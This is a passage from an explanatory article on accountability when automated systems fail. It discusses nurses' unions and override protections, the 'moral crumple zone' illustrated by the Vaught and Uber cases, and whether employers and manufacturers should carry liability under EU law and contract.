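Unions could negotiate protections that the law lacks. Nurses who picketed NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital last winter carried signs against AI as well as signs about pay. Mills Rodrigo reports a National Nurses United survey in which many members disagreed with AI-written risk assessments and handoffs, but he describes no contract clause on overriding AI. The union mainly demands more nurses, through a federal law on staffing ratios.

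A clause that let nurses override AI without punishment would address a real problem, since only 38 per cent of the nurses in the Black Book poll felt safe doing so. To be useful, it would also have to limit the paperwork, because a nurse who must write a paragraph to justify each override will soon start accepting the recommendations instead. The clause would protect only nurses who notice that the software is wrong. Overloaded nurses who miss the error need more time, so the demand for staffing would probably help them more.

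### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Two American cases fit the description in part. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, overrode a computerised medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. She said overrides were routine at the hospital. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, while the hospital faced no criminal charge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at her phone. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

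Neither person was supervising several AI systems, and the Uber operator had too little to do. The cases show who went to court, not who paid. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence, so in a civil claim the hospital or its insurer generally compensates the patient.

The argument for holding the individual clinician responsible is that she acts last and can see the patient. Professionals accept a duty to check, and without consequences some would check less. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* expects investigators to look at whether overseers followed the developer's instructions. But a nurse does not choose how many alerts she gets, and punishing her for missing one of 56 does not reduce the time it takes to answer the rest. It may also stop her colleagues from reporting their own near misses. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission must let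 staff report failures without fear of retaliation and, after a serious error, offer support that focuses more on the process than on blame. They can still hold people accountable for negligence.

Employers buy the systems, set the staffing and decide who gets which alerts, so liability for errors gives them a reason to fix the causes. The main objection to liability is that employers may protect themselves by adding checks. Committee members in Boston already feared that an inspector would blame the hospital for a missing alert, and the threat of damages would strengthen that fear.

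Manufacturers choose the thresholds and the screen design, and they know more than their customers about the software's errors. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that covers software. Bauer explains that the new directive obliges companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. This could help a patient who cannot analyse a model. It could also make overload worse, because manufacturers who fear claims over missed cases would have another reason to set their thresholds low.

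Customers can also try to secure good supervision by contract. Suppose a company sells remote monitoring to a hospital and promises that an attentive person oversees the software. The hospital cannot check that person's attention, so it asks for a payment whenever the monitoring fails. If each failure costs the hospital *v* and it can prove a share *θ* of the failures, Bauer shows that the payment must be at least *v*/*θ*. A hospital that loses €100,000 per failure and can prove half of them needs €200,000 for each proven failure to break even. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human backup as a reason to enforce one.

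The hardest case is one in which every product works as designed. For example, a nurse who answers alerts as fast as anyone could might still miss a true one because alerts from five manufacturers' products arrived in the same ten minutes. No manufacturer knew about the other four, but the hospital installed all five products, so the strongest claim is against the hospital. To prove it, the patient's lawyers would need a record of every alert that reached the nurse in those ten minutes.
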